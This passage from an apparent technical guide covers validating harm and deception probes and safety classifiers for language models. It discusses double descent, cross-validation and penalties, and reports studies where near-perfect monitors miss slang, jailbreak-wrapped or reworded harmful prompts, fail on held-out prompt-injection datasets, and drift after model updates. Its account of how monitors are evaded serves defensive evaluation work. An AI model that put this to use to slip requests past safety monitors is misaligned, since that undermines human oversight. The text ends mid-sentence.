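In five-fold cross-validation, each validated model is trained on only 80% of the examples used to train the shipped model. Refitting on all the examples moves the interpolation threshold, which for an unpenalised least-squares probe is at one input per training example. With 5,000 labelled prompts, test error peaks at 4,000 inputs during cross-validation and at 5,000 after refitting. A single split into 4,000 training and 1,000 validation prompts has the same effect if the team later refits on both sets.

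This can reverse the ranking of two candidates. Suppose the signal has a total strength of 25 and the noise variance is 1. Candidate A has 1,000 inputs that carry all of the signal, while candidate B has 200 inputs that carry 15 of the 25 units. The team fits both by minimum-norm least squares.

The formulas given earlier for the size of the peak hold in the limit of large problems. Belkin, Hsu and Xu derived exact ones for any number of examples, assuming Gaussian inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. For n training examples and p inputs that carry S units of signal and miss M units, the expected excess error is

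M + (M + 1) × p/(n − p − 1) if p is at most n − 2

M + S × (1 − n/p) + (M + 1) × n/(p − n − 1) if p is at least n + 2

and it is infinite for the three values of p in between. The 1 in M + 1 is the noise variance.

With 1,000 labelled examples, each fold trains on 800. The excess errors are

A: 25 × (1 − 800/1,000) + 800/199 = 9.0

B: 10 + 11 × 200/599 = 13.7

so the team picks A and refits it on all 1,000 examples. A now has as many inputs as examples, and its expected error is infinite. On any one dataset the error is finite, but it is usually in the thousands. B would have had an excess error of 12.8.

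With 1,250 labelled examples, the opposite happens. Each fold trains on 1,000, which puts A on its peak, so the team picks B. Refitted on 1,250 examples, A would have done much better:

A: 1,000/249 = 4.0

B: 10 + 11 × 200/1,049 = 12.1

The held-out scores were accurate in both cases, but they described models trained on fewer examples than the shipped one.

The reversal can also happen when the numbers don't match exactly. By the same formulas, A is worse than B when it trains on about 915 to 1,080 examples. Five-fold cross-validation therefore tends to pick the wrong candidate if the team has about 915 to 1,080 labelled examples in total, or about 1,145 to 1,350.

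### A modest penalty removes most of the effect

By the earlier rule for isotropic inputs, A's best ridge penalty is λ = 40. When A trains on 1,000 examples, its squared singular values average 1,000, so this penalty shrinks the fit along a direction of average strength by only about 4%. It mainly affects the few weak directions that cause the peak.

The table shows the excess errors with the best penalty for each candidate, using the limiting formula for large problems.

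| Training examples | A, no penalty | A, best penalty | B, no penalty | B, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | Infinite | 4.5 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| 1,250 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 12.1 | 11.8 |

With the penalty, A wins at every size, so refitting no longer changes which candidate is better. The penalty doesn't have to be exactly right. With 1,000 examples, setting λ to 10, a quarter of its best value, gives A an excess error of 5.8. But λ = 1 is too light a penalty to help, because A's excess error is then 15.7 and B wins again.

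The best λ in this example is the same for 800 examples as for 1,000, so a value tuned on the folds still suits the refitted probe. This assumes that the training loss sums the squared errors. Some software averages them instead, which makes the penalty 25% heavier after refitting at the same setting, but this does little harm here.

Lei notes that cross-validation often picks a penalty that is slightly too light. A common correction is to take the heaviest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. For a probe near its threshold, a penalty that is somewhat too heavy is usually safer than one that is too light.

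### When more labels make a probe worse

A gets worse between 800 and 1,000 examples even though the new examples are as good as the old ones. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran analysed this effect in a probe with 1,000 inputs, a signal of strength 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the earlier limiting formula gives an excess error of about

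(1 − n/1,000) + 0.01 × n/(1,000 − n)

The two terms are again the missed signal and the noise error. Here is what this formula and its counterpart for larger training sets give:

| Training examples | Missed signal | Noise error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,053 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

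At 990 examples, the probe does no better than one that gives every prompt a score of zero. A team that starts with 900 labels has to collect about 150 more to get back to its original error. If it checked after adding 90 and saw the error rise, it might blame the new labels or stop collecting, although 2,000 labels would have cut the error to a small fraction of its starting value. Nakkiran's simulations, averaged over 50 trials, closely matched the theory.

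One new example can do so much damage because it may differ very little from the examples the probe has already trained on. Each example has a squared length of about 1,000, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. After the probe has trained on n examples, only about 1,000 − n of the next example's squared length lies in new directions. That is half of it after 500 examples, but only about 1% after 990. The probe has to fit the new label using only this part, and when the part is small, that takes large weights, as in the earlier example with two prompts.

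These errors are averages, but a team has only one dataset. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the error varies around its average from one dataset to another. Under certain assumptions, comparing the confidence intervals for two training-set sizes confirms that the larger set gives the higher error.

Neural networks can also get worse with more data, as the earlier translation experiment showed. However, Nakkiran and colleagues saw no such case when they stopped training each network at its best point, though they knew of no reason it could not happen.

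### Too few folds

Five-fold cross-validation can overestimate the error of models with many inputs, even far from the peak. In *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018) simulated the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, using 1,000 inputs and 250 examples. Averaged over 500 datasets, cross-validation with 3, 5 and 10 folds overestimated the true error. The overestimate shrank as the number of folds grew, and leave-one-out cross-validation was the least biased.

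Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020) found the same pattern in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error*, using 2,000 inputs, 500 examples and a penalty that combines the lasso with ridge. When inputs outnumber examples, each example carries a lot of information, so removing a fifth of the examples changes the model substantially.

An overestimate of the error doesn't affect the choice if it is the same for every candidate. It matters when some candidates gain more than others from the extra data, because using too few folds then favours the candidates that need less data. Near the peak, cross-validation can also underestimate the error. In the example with 1,000 labelled examples, five-fold cross-validation greatly underestimates the error of the refitted A.

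Using more folds brings the training sets in validation closer in size to the one used for refitting. With 1,000 examples and ten folds, the team still wrongly picks A, which has an excess error of 11.6 against 13.1 for B. With twenty folds, each model trains on 950 examples and the errors are 20.6 for A and 12.9 for B, so the team correctly picks B. With 1,250 examples, ten folds are enough for the team to correctly pick A.

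Leave-one-out validation requires more training. Rahnama Rad and Maleki offer a shortcut for penalised linear models, including logistic regression. It fits the model once on all the data, then estimates how the weights would change without each example by taking a single step of Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by repeated straight-line approximation. They prove that in large problems the result is close to true leave-one-out.

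For a probe that may be near its threshold, a large change in training-set size is a more serious risk than choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal models, which does little harm. Classical theory can seem to favor a small training set because, as Lei explains, reliably telling such models apart may require using most of the data for scoring.

### Letting validation choose the amount of data

If a probe does better with 800 examples than with 1,000, the team could simply train it on 800. Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating multiple descents*, turned this idea into a general procedure. They call it risk monotonisation, because it keeps the expected error (the risk) from rising as data are added. The basic version works as follows:

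1. Set aside a small random part of the data for validation.
2. List a range of training-set sizes, from a small number of examples up to nearly all of the rest.
3. For each size, draw one or more random subsets of the remaining data and train the same kind of model on each. If there are several subsets, average the predictions of their models.
4. Score the result for each size on the validation set.
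5. Ship the model, or the average of models, with the lowest validation error, without refitting it.

The procedure tunes the amount of training data like any other setting. In large problems, its error is no higher than the original method's lowest error at any training-set size up to the full one. The proof mainly requires the method's error to approach a predictable curve as the problem grows, and the true relation doesn't have to be linear. If the team also includes a model that always predicts zero, the error can't be much higher than that model's, even at the threshold.

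Patil and colleagues tested the procedure on minimum-norm least squares with 1,000 examples and between 100 and 10,000 inputs. They used 100 examples for validation and the other 900 for training, trying training sizes in steps of 50. The procedure removed the peak in error. At some numbers of inputs, it did slightly worse than an ordinary fit to all 1,000 examples, because it used 100 of them for validation. This difference disappeared with 2,500 examples. Averaging over several subsets lowered the error further, especially near the threshold.

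A second version of the procedure can do better still. It trains a model on one part of the data, measures its errors on a separate part, and fits a second model to those errors as a correction. The parts must be separate because an interpolating model has no errors to correct on its own training data.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the remedies to candidates A and B. Each entry gives the candidate the team would be expected to choose and the excess error of the model it would ship.

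| Procedure | 1,000 labelled examples | 1,250 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Five folds, then refit | A, infinite | B, 12.1 |
| Five folds, ship a model from one fold | A, 9.0 | B, 12.8 |
| Twenty folds, then refit | B, 12.8 | A, 4.0 |
| Risk monotonisation, one subset per size, a tenth of the data held out | A, 9.0 | A, 8.1 |
| Five folds with tuned ridge penalties, then refit | A, 4.5 | A, 2.6 |

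Shipping a validated model without refitting prevents the worst outcome, because the team deploys the same model it scored. However, the team loses a fifth of its training data, and with 1,250 examples it still rejects A, because training on four-fifths of them puts A at its error peak.

Twenty folds lead to the right choice in both cases. But with 1,000 examples, B is the right choice among refitted models because an unpenalised A is useless at that size. Risk monotonisation makes A usable by training it on only 800 examples. With 1,250 examples, it trains A on the 1,125 that remain after the split, and A's error is about twice what refitting would give.

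The tuned penalty does best in both cases because it uses all the data and addresses the cause of the peak, but this advantage depends on the training method having a penalty that works this well. Risk monotonisation needs no such penalty and treats the training method as a black box, so a team could also use it with a classifier whose threshold is hard to locate.

The team should score the refitted model on a final test set, whichever procedure it uses. This test would expose A's severe failure at 1,000 examples. It would not show that A was the better choice at 1,250, because the team would have tested only B.

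### Variation between seeds near the peak

Near its threshold, a model's error also depends heavily on which training examples happen to be drawn. Across many random sets of 800 examples, A's excess error would typically stay within about 10% of 9.0. With sets of 1,000, the 75th percentile of its excess error would be more than ten times the 25th.

A neural network's validation score also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A single run at each size can therefore give a misleading ranking near the threshold. If a network there wins on validation because of a lucky seed, the team can ship that trained network, but it shouldn't expect the same result from refitting with the same seed, because new training data change the path of training. If the team plans to refit, it should choose a configuration by comparing average scores over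 several seeds.

It can also average the predictions of the networks themselves. If part of each network's squared error is common to all seeds and the rest is independent between them, the average of k networks has an error of

common part + individual part / k

For example, if the common part of the error is 4 and the individual part is 36, one network has an error of 40 and the average of five networks has 11.2. Away from the threshold, the individual part is usually smaller, which fits the earlier finding that averaging networks helps most near the peak. Averaging can't remove the common part, which includes any mistake that all the networks learn from the same wrong labels.

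An unpenalised least-squares probe is the same for every seed, because a given training set has only one minimum-norm solution. To get different probes to average, the team has to vary the training examples, as Patil and colleagues do with their random subsets, or vary which activation values each probe receives.

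## What does a near-perfect validation score say about other inputs?

A near-perfect validation score shows that a classifier separates harmful from harmless examples of the kinds in the validation set. It is weak evidence about other kinds of input, because many different classifiers can separate the same examples yet classify new ones differently. The guarantees given so far depend on validation prompts resembling the prompts a classifier receives in use. In practice, attackers reword their requests, users bring new topics and developers update the monitored model.

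### Why many classifiers reach the ceiling

Suppose a probe scores each prompt by two properties:

score = a × wording + b × request

Wording is +1 if the prompt sounds alarming and −1 otherwise. Request is +1 if the prompt asks for something harmful and −1 otherwise. In an ordinary validation set, the two nearly always agree. If they agree on every prompt, any probe that gives them positive weights a and b has an AUROC of exactly 1.

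Suppose attackers ask for harmful things in innocent words, and ordinary users ask for harmless things in alarming words. A probe with b larger than a still ranks all of these prompts correctly, but one with a larger than b ranks every harmless prompt above every harmful one. No score computed on the original validation set can distinguish the two probes.

With thousands of activation values instead of two properties, a probe can separate the same prompts in far more ways, and the training procedure determines which one it uses. In logistic regression, this depends heavily on the ridge penalty. A very heavy penalty keeps all the weights close to zero, and if the classes are equal in size, the weight vector points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. A very light penalty gives the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. The two probes' weight vectors can point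 in very different directions even when both probes have an AUROC of 1.

Small differences between near-perfect scores are also a poor guide to how classifiers will perform on other inputs. 300 harmful and 300 harmless validation prompts form 90,000 pairs, so a difference of 0.001 in AUROC amounts to 90 pairs. One unusual harmful prompt that scores below 90 harmless ones can account for the whole difference.

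### Near-perfect monitors on reworded prompts

Mishra and colleagues measured how far monitors with near-perfect scores can diverge. They studied 15 language models from four developers and 38 ways of scoring a prompt from its activations. The 38 ways differed in method, training set and the token whose activations they used. This was either the last token of the user's instruction or the last token before the model's reply, where the activations also reflect what the model is about to do.

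One test set held 600 new prompts from the same sources as the main training sets. A second held 2,248 reworded prompts. Some were harmful requests written in slang, dialect or technical terms, or placed inside persuasive arguments or jailbreaks. Others were harmless requests placed inside the same jailbreaks, or with alarming words added, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

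Every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the ordinary prompts, at both positions and with every amount of training data. The table compares monitors that read the end of the instruction with classifiers that use only the text. All except Llama Guard 3 were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class. In the last column, each threshold flags as many harmless reworded prompts as the monitored model refused, which was 4.5% for the median model.

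| Classifier | AUROC, ordinary prompts | AUROC, reworded prompts | Harmful reworded prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard (compares activations with class averages, over all layers) | At least 0.998 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | At least 0.998 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network probe | At least 0.998 | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79 | 33% |
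| Llama Guard 3 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 40% |

The figures for reworded prompts are medians over the 15 models. The models themselves refused 32% of the harmful reworded prompts, so several of these monitors added little or nothing.

The word-frequency classifier ranked the reworded prompts better than the published version of Latent Guard in all 15 models, but a team choosing by scores on ordinary prompts would pick Latent Guard. Mishra and colleagues conclude that AUROC on ordinary prompts does not help in choosing between monitors.

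Thresholds transferred to other inputs no better than rankings did. The linear probe, with its threshold set to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the reworded prompts.

More training data could also make a monitor worse on reworded prompts without any sign of it in validation. When applied just before the reply, the linear probe caught 40% of harmful reworded prompts after training on 100 examples per class, 36% after 500 and 30% after 2,000. Mishra and colleagues think that the probe trained on few examples mostly detected whether the model was about to refuse, which worked fairly well on these prompts, and that more harm labels pulled it away from that signal. The decline is probably not the rise in error that extra data can cause near the interpolation threshold, though it looks similar. The probe has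 just as many inputs at the end of the instruction, and there its AUROC on reworded prompts was higher with 2,000 examples per class than any activation monitor's was with 500.

### When a tie rule chooses the probe

Mishra and colleagues chose the linear probe's layer and ridge penalty by five-fold cross-validated AUROC. With 100 examples per class, every penalty they tried scored about 1, so they treated scores within 0.001 of each other as ties. They broke ties by choosing the lowest cross-validated log loss, then the lightest penalty, then the middle layer.

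When several candidates tie for the highest score, many programs keep the first. If the list of penalties starts with the heaviest, that rule selects the heaviest of the tied penalties. Mishra and colleagues also ran this version, and the resulting probe pointed almost exactly along the difference between the class averages.

| Position | Tie rule | Harmful reworded prompts caught | Dependence on the model's own refusals |
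|---|---|---|---|
| End of the instruction | Log loss first | 26% | 0.09 |
| End of the instruction | First maximum | 25% | 0.10 |
| Just before the reply | Log loss first | 40% | 0.25 |
| Just before the reply | First maximum | 48% | 0.44 |

The choice of rule made little difference when the probe read activations at the end of the instruction. When it read them just before the reply, the careless rule produced the probe that caught more harmful prompts than any other activation monitor in the study.

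This rule, which few papers mention, changed what the monitor detected as well as how well it worked. The last column is zero for a score that ignores which prompts the model refuses, and about 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. The probe's value is 0.44, so it is close to a copy of the model's decision whether to refuse. It would be a poor safeguard against requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones a team most needs a monitor for.

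Bajwa and Poesio faced the same kind of tie when choosing a layer for their deception probes. Cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 of a 32-layer model, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12, the earlier of the two best. Four of their five probes then had an AUROC above 0.95 on one outside dataset, but the best probe on another reached only 0.706.

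They suggest that the difference comes from how each dataset defines deception. In the training data and the easier outside set, the honest and deceptive versions use the same assistant's words and differ only in the surrounding situation. In the harder set, the assistant's answers differ. They tested only layer 12 on the outside data, so their results can't show whether another of the tied layers would have done better.

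Classifiers with less than perfect validation scores can also do much worse on other inputs. Their probes for high-stakes conversations had AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996 on examples held out from the training data, but each scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real conversations.

### Holding out whole datasets

Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the data before splitting it, so every fold contains prompts from every source. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses both methods to evaluate classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets.

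*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) applied the same comparison to probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. In five-fold cross-validation, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998, which varied by about 0.0001 between folds. When whole datasets were held out, mean AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across five probe designs. Accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 82%.

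The AUROC figures come from only seven of the 29 datasets, because the others contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. That imbalance also helps explain why five-fold scores were so high. A classifier could ignore what a prompt asks for, recognise which dataset it came from, and give that dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score. With the dataset sizes and shares that David and colleagues report, this classifier would have a five-fold AUROC of about 0.99, but it would have no basis for scoring prompts from a dataset it had never seen.

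The table shows accuracy on three of the held-out datasets. AgentDojo and BIPIA consist mostly of malicious instructions planted in material that an AI system reads, such as emails. SafeGuard contains both malicious and harmless prompts.

| Probe | Mean AUROC, seven datasets | AgentDojo | BIPIA | SafeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 22% | 40% | 98% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 53% | 56% | 96% |
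| Neural network, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 84% | 33% | 94% |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.918 | 78% | 37% | 96% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 28% | 59% | 95% |

The best probe on AgentDojo is the worst on BIPIA, and the simplest probe is the best on SafeGuard. David and colleagues observe that the choice of held-out dataset affected the results more than the choice of probe. They also report that *When Benchmarks Lie* found a similar pattern for layers, with no single layer best on all of its datasets.

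One threshold also didn't suit every dataset. At a threshold of 0.5, each of the five probes flagged more than 97% of the prompts in one harmless dataset. The neural network probe's AUROC averaged 0.844 when computed within each of the seven datasets, but was 0.747 when David and colleagues pooled the prompts. The probe ranked prompts fairly well within a dataset, but its scores weren't comparable across datasets.

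### Is interpolation to blame?

A peak in test error would appear on ordinary validation prompts as well as unfamiliar ones. These classifiers scored almost perfectly on ordinary prompts, so a peak can't explain their failures on unfamiliar ones. Word-frequency classifiers, linear probes and large fine-tuned models also all lost accuracy on reworded prompts, despite their very different capacities.

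Interpolation can also do harm because a model with enough capacity can fit its training data perfectly by relying on a shortcut that works for most examples and memorising the exceptions.

Suppose a team has 4,000 training prompts, labelled +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. The presence or absence of alarming wording matches the label in 3,800 of them and contradicts it in the other 200. A genuine sign of harm matches the label every time, but it is only about a third as strong in the activations as alarming wording. Each prompt also has some accidental activation values that no other prompt shares, which the probe can use to memorise that prompt's label. Let m² be the squared length of these values. As the probe gets more inputs, m² grows and memorising a label takes smaller weights.

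The minimum-norm probe fits all 4,000 labels exactly, whatever m² is. Its scores for new harmful prompts are:

| m² | Wording agrees with the label | Wording points the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.90 | −0.27 |

The sign changes at m² = 95. Below that, memorising 200 exceptions takes larger weights than using the genuine indicator of harm. Above it, the probe relies mainly on wording and misclassifies every new prompt whose wording is misleading. If 5% of validation prompts are exceptions, as in training, the probe with m² = 200 has an overall error rate of 5% and an AUROC of 0.9975, even though it misclassifies every exception.

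In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging models that already fitted their training data lowered average test error on two image datasets but raised error on rare groups. They had given examples from the rare groups extra weight in the training loss, which helps only while the model can't fit every example. Discarding examples from the common group worked better. In the example above, extra weight would change nothing, because the probe's error on every training prompt is already zero. If the team kept only 200 prompts of each kind, wording would no longer predict the label and the probe would give it no weight.

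*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reached a different conclusion for ordinary training, where developers don't know the groups and can't weight them. Across several image and text model designs, larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models often did better. The two findings are compatible because extra weight on rare groups can give a small model a low error on them, an advantage that larger models lose and ordinary training never provides. Most probes are closer to the setting of Pham and colleagues, since they build on pretrained models and teams rarely know which shortcuts their data contain.

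A ridge penalty does not prevent a probe from relying on shortcuts. In the example, a penalty of λ has the same effect on the weights for wording and for the genuine sign as increasing m² by λ. A probe with m² = 50 and a penalty of 150 therefore relies on wording just as much as one with m² = 200 and no penalty, even though the penalized probe no longer fits its training labels exactly. The penalty that removes a peak in ordinary test error can make reliance on shortcuts worse.

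A team can find out whether the peak or the training data is causing its classifier's errors by training the classifier with several penalty strengths and scoring each version on ordinary validation prompts and on prompts from a held-out source. If a version with almost no penalty does badly on both sets and a moderate penalty fixes both, the cause is probably the peak. If every version does well on the ordinary prompts and badly on the held-out source, the cause is more likely the training data, and any classifier trained on that data may fail in the same way.

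### The best penalty depends on the inputs

Even without a misleading shortcut, the best ridge penalty for validation prompts may be wrong for the prompts in use. Take one direction in the activations, with singular value d in the training data and true weight β. If the noise variance is s² and the inputs in use vary along this direction with variance v, the direction adds an expected squared error of

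v × (λ²β² + s²d²) / (d² + λ)²

For a single direction, the best penalty is s²/β², whatever v is. But the probe uses one penalty, λ, for all directions, so the best λ is a compromise weighted toward the directions in which the inputs vary most.

For example, suppose a probe has 1,000 training prompts, a noise variance of 1 and two uncorrelated directions. The common direction has d² = 1,000 and a true weight of 1. The rare one has d² = 10 and a true weight of 0.1. The common direction has a variance of 1 and the rare one has a variance of 0.01 in both the training and validation prompts. After deployment, a new kind of traffic raises the rare direction's variance to 1.

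| Penalty | Error on validation prompts | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 11 (best for validation) | 0.0014 | 0.027 |
| λ = 43 (best in use) | 0.0027 | 0.013 |

Validation picks a penalty with twice the error in use of the better one, because the better one has twice the validation error. This would happen even with unlimited validation prompts. But if the direction that starts to vary has a large true weight, the best penalty in use tends to be lighter than the one validation picks.

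The theorems on tuned penalties described earlier don't cover this case, because they assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A team that expects new kinds of traffic should therefore use held-out sources to choose both the penalty and the probe design.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A team could try to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to a more careful check, instead of trying to classify every new kind of input correctly. This is called out-of-distribution detection. A common method treats low confidence from a trained classifier as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

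Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* whether this ability also follows a double descent curve. For least-squares classifiers on Gaussian inputs, they defined an error that is low when the classifier is confident on familiar inputs and unsure on unfamiliar ones. They proved that the expected error lies between two constant multiples of an expression with the same form as Belkin, Hsu and Xu's formula for test error, so it becomes infinite at the same place.

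They then trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, at widths from 1 to 128, with 20% of the training labels wrong. They tested how well each network's confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from images in other collections. For methods based on the network's outputs, detection improved with width, got worse near the interpolation threshold and then improved again. Some methods based on internal features did not show this pattern, and the position of the threshold varied somewhat between methods and test collections.

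The table compares the best network below the threshold with the widest network, using one output-based method and a set of scene photographs as the unfamiliar images. The accuracy column shows the widest network's CIFAR-10 accuracy divided by the other's.

| Network | Accuracy, wide ÷ narrow | Detection AUROC, narrow | Detection AUROC, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block convolutional network | 0.99 | 0.681 | 0.597 |
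| ResNet-18 | 1.08 | 0.691 | 0.725 |
| Swin transformer | 1.07 | 0.601 | 0.708 |
| Vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.648 | 0.705 |

For two of the four networks, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well they detect unfamiliar images. The narrow and wide convolutional networks have almost the same accuracy, but the narrow one is much better at detection. The wide vision transformer is clearly less accurate than the narrow one but detects unfamiliar images better. A team that wants a classifier to do both well therefore has to measure detection as well as accuracy.

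Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest a measure that needs no unfamiliar images. It compares how tightly the network's internal features cluster within each class with how far apart the classes are. In their results, when the wide network's clusters were tighter than the narrow network's, the wide network was usually better at detecting unfamiliar images. They call for tests on more datasets, and none of their experiments involves harmful prompts or language models.

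### When the monitored model changes

An activation monitor can also receive unfamiliar inputs when the prompts stay the same, because the activations it reads change whenever developers update the monitored model.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in every case.

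The false-alarm rate was much less stable. It at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first group, which start from base models. In the second group, which mostly start from models already trained to follow instructions, it at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differ in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

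The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B's instruction-following version replaced its base model, while the AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. In the case where the false-alarm rate fell, the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, and the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 15%. Changes in the spread of the scores matter too. Shire and Kim found that the mean and standard deviation together predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, while the mean alone did so in 73%.

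This failure came from a misplaced threshold, not from interpolation. Probes that Shire and Kim retrained on the updated models separated the classes about as well as the old ones did, so the information was still there. But the penalty may affect how well a probe's ranking survives. The largest fall in AUROC at any layer was 0.106 with tuned penalties and 0.157 with the much lighter default penalty of a standard software library. The first group's probes had more inputs than training prompts, so without a penalty they could have fitted every label.

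This problem is easy to repair without new labels. The team keeps the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and sets the threshold again. In all nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target on average. But resetting the threshold can't restore lost detection. In the largest case above, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the repair.

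A team can also use the stored prompts to decide whether an update needs attention. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, a check based on the mean and spread of the prompts' scores detected 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. A check that looked for large falls in AUROC detected 2%.

### Better ways to choose

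A team should at least keep copies and rewordings of a request on the same side of a split. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that their original splits put the same requests in both training and test data, and that some prompts contained item numbers related to the label. In a later study, they fixed the numbering and kept each group of related requests together. A probe that predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B would respond unsafely then had an AUROC of 0.983, and the same kind of probe scored between 0.889 and 0.938 on three other models.

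Keeping related requests together doesn't test a classifier on new sources. To do that, Li and colleagues froze probes that detect harmful requests and applied them to a dataset from another source. The probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a frozen word-frequency classifier. This gap is useful for choosing between classifiers because an ordinary split might have hidden it.

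When a team splits its data by source, the number of sources limits the precision of the estimate. The linear probe of David and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.814 over seven datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.164. The standard error of that mean is about 0.06, and more prompts from the same seven datasets would hardly reduce it. Comparing two probes dataset by dataset helps, because both are tested on the same easy and hard datasets. The team also needs a source for the final test that it didn't use to choose the classifier.

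**Hard negatives** are harmless examples that look harmful. They stop a classifier from getting a perfect score by reacting to alarming words, but they may prevent false alarms only on the kinds of example they include. In their larger training sets, Mishra and colleagues included many harmless requests that sound harmful. When they set the threshold on harmless prompts with alarming words, the linear probe at the end of the instruction caught far more harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did. But at the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak wrapping, compared with 4% for the refusals. Hard negatives should therefore come in several kinds, and the team should measure false alarms for each kind separately.

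Choosing the classifier with the highest score on its worst group reduces the chance that a good average hides a failure. Among the five probes in the earlier table, the attention probe has the best mean AUROC, and the probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens has the best accuracy over all 29 datasets. But a team that judges each probe by its lowest accuracy on the seven datasets with both classes would choose the linear probe that averages the last 16 tokens. Its lowest accuracy is 53%, and every other probe's is 37% or lower.

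This rule is sensitive to the choice of groups. If the team used all 29 datasets, the comparison could depend only on the harmless dataset where every probe scored below 3%, and differences there would reveal little about the probes' other strengths. Small groups also make the comparison less reliable, because the lowest of many noisy scores is often low by chance. A team should choose groups that matter in use, give each enough examples, and set the threshold properly before comparing accuracies.

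A team should decide before validation how small a difference counts as a tie and how to break one. Log loss on the same prompts is a weak tie-breaker because it measures confidence on familiar inputs. It is better to keep all the tied candidates and compare them on a held-out source or on reworded prompts. If no such data exist, the team can at least run the candidates on unlabelled traffic and see how often they disagree. If they disagree often, the choice matters and validation hasn't settled it, and experts can then label some of the disputed prompts.

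## What happens when the labels are wrong, as with refusal detectors?

Wrong training labels make a classifier worse, and wrong validation labels make its score inaccurate. If the errors are random and equally common in both classes, validation still tends to rank classifiers correctly. If the errors follow a pattern, a classifier can raise its validation score by learning that pattern. Refusal detectors are especially prone to this problem because developers often label refusals by searching for stock phrases.

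### Wrong labels in training

Wrong training labels act as noise, so they raise the error peak. Suppose labels are +1 or −1 and a random 10% have the wrong sign. These errors have a variance of 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. By the earlier formula, they add about 3.2 to the squared error of a least-squares probe with 3,600 inputs and 4,000 prompts. For comparison, a probe that scores every prompt zero has a squared error of 1.

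Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, gave random labels to some of the training images in two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, then trained networks of many widths on each. More noise produced a higher peak on both datasets. With the original digit labels, the peak was very small, and they attribute it to mistakes already in the dataset.

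Larger networks can still do well after fitting wrong labels. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with some training answers wrong. Past the threshold, wider networks did better on new sums even though they reproduced the wrong training answers. Early in training, the networks memorised wrong answers faster than they learned correct ones, so stopping early may not protect a model from wrong labels.

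Both studies kept their test labels clean, so the scores accurately show how much the noise harmed each network. A safety team usually takes its training and validation labels from the same source, so label errors make its validation scores inaccurate too.

### Random errors in validation labels

Suppose a detector has a true error rate of e and the validation labels are wrong at a rate of q, independently of the detector's mistakes. The detector disagrees with a label when the detector is right and the label is wrong, or the other way round. When both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. This gives

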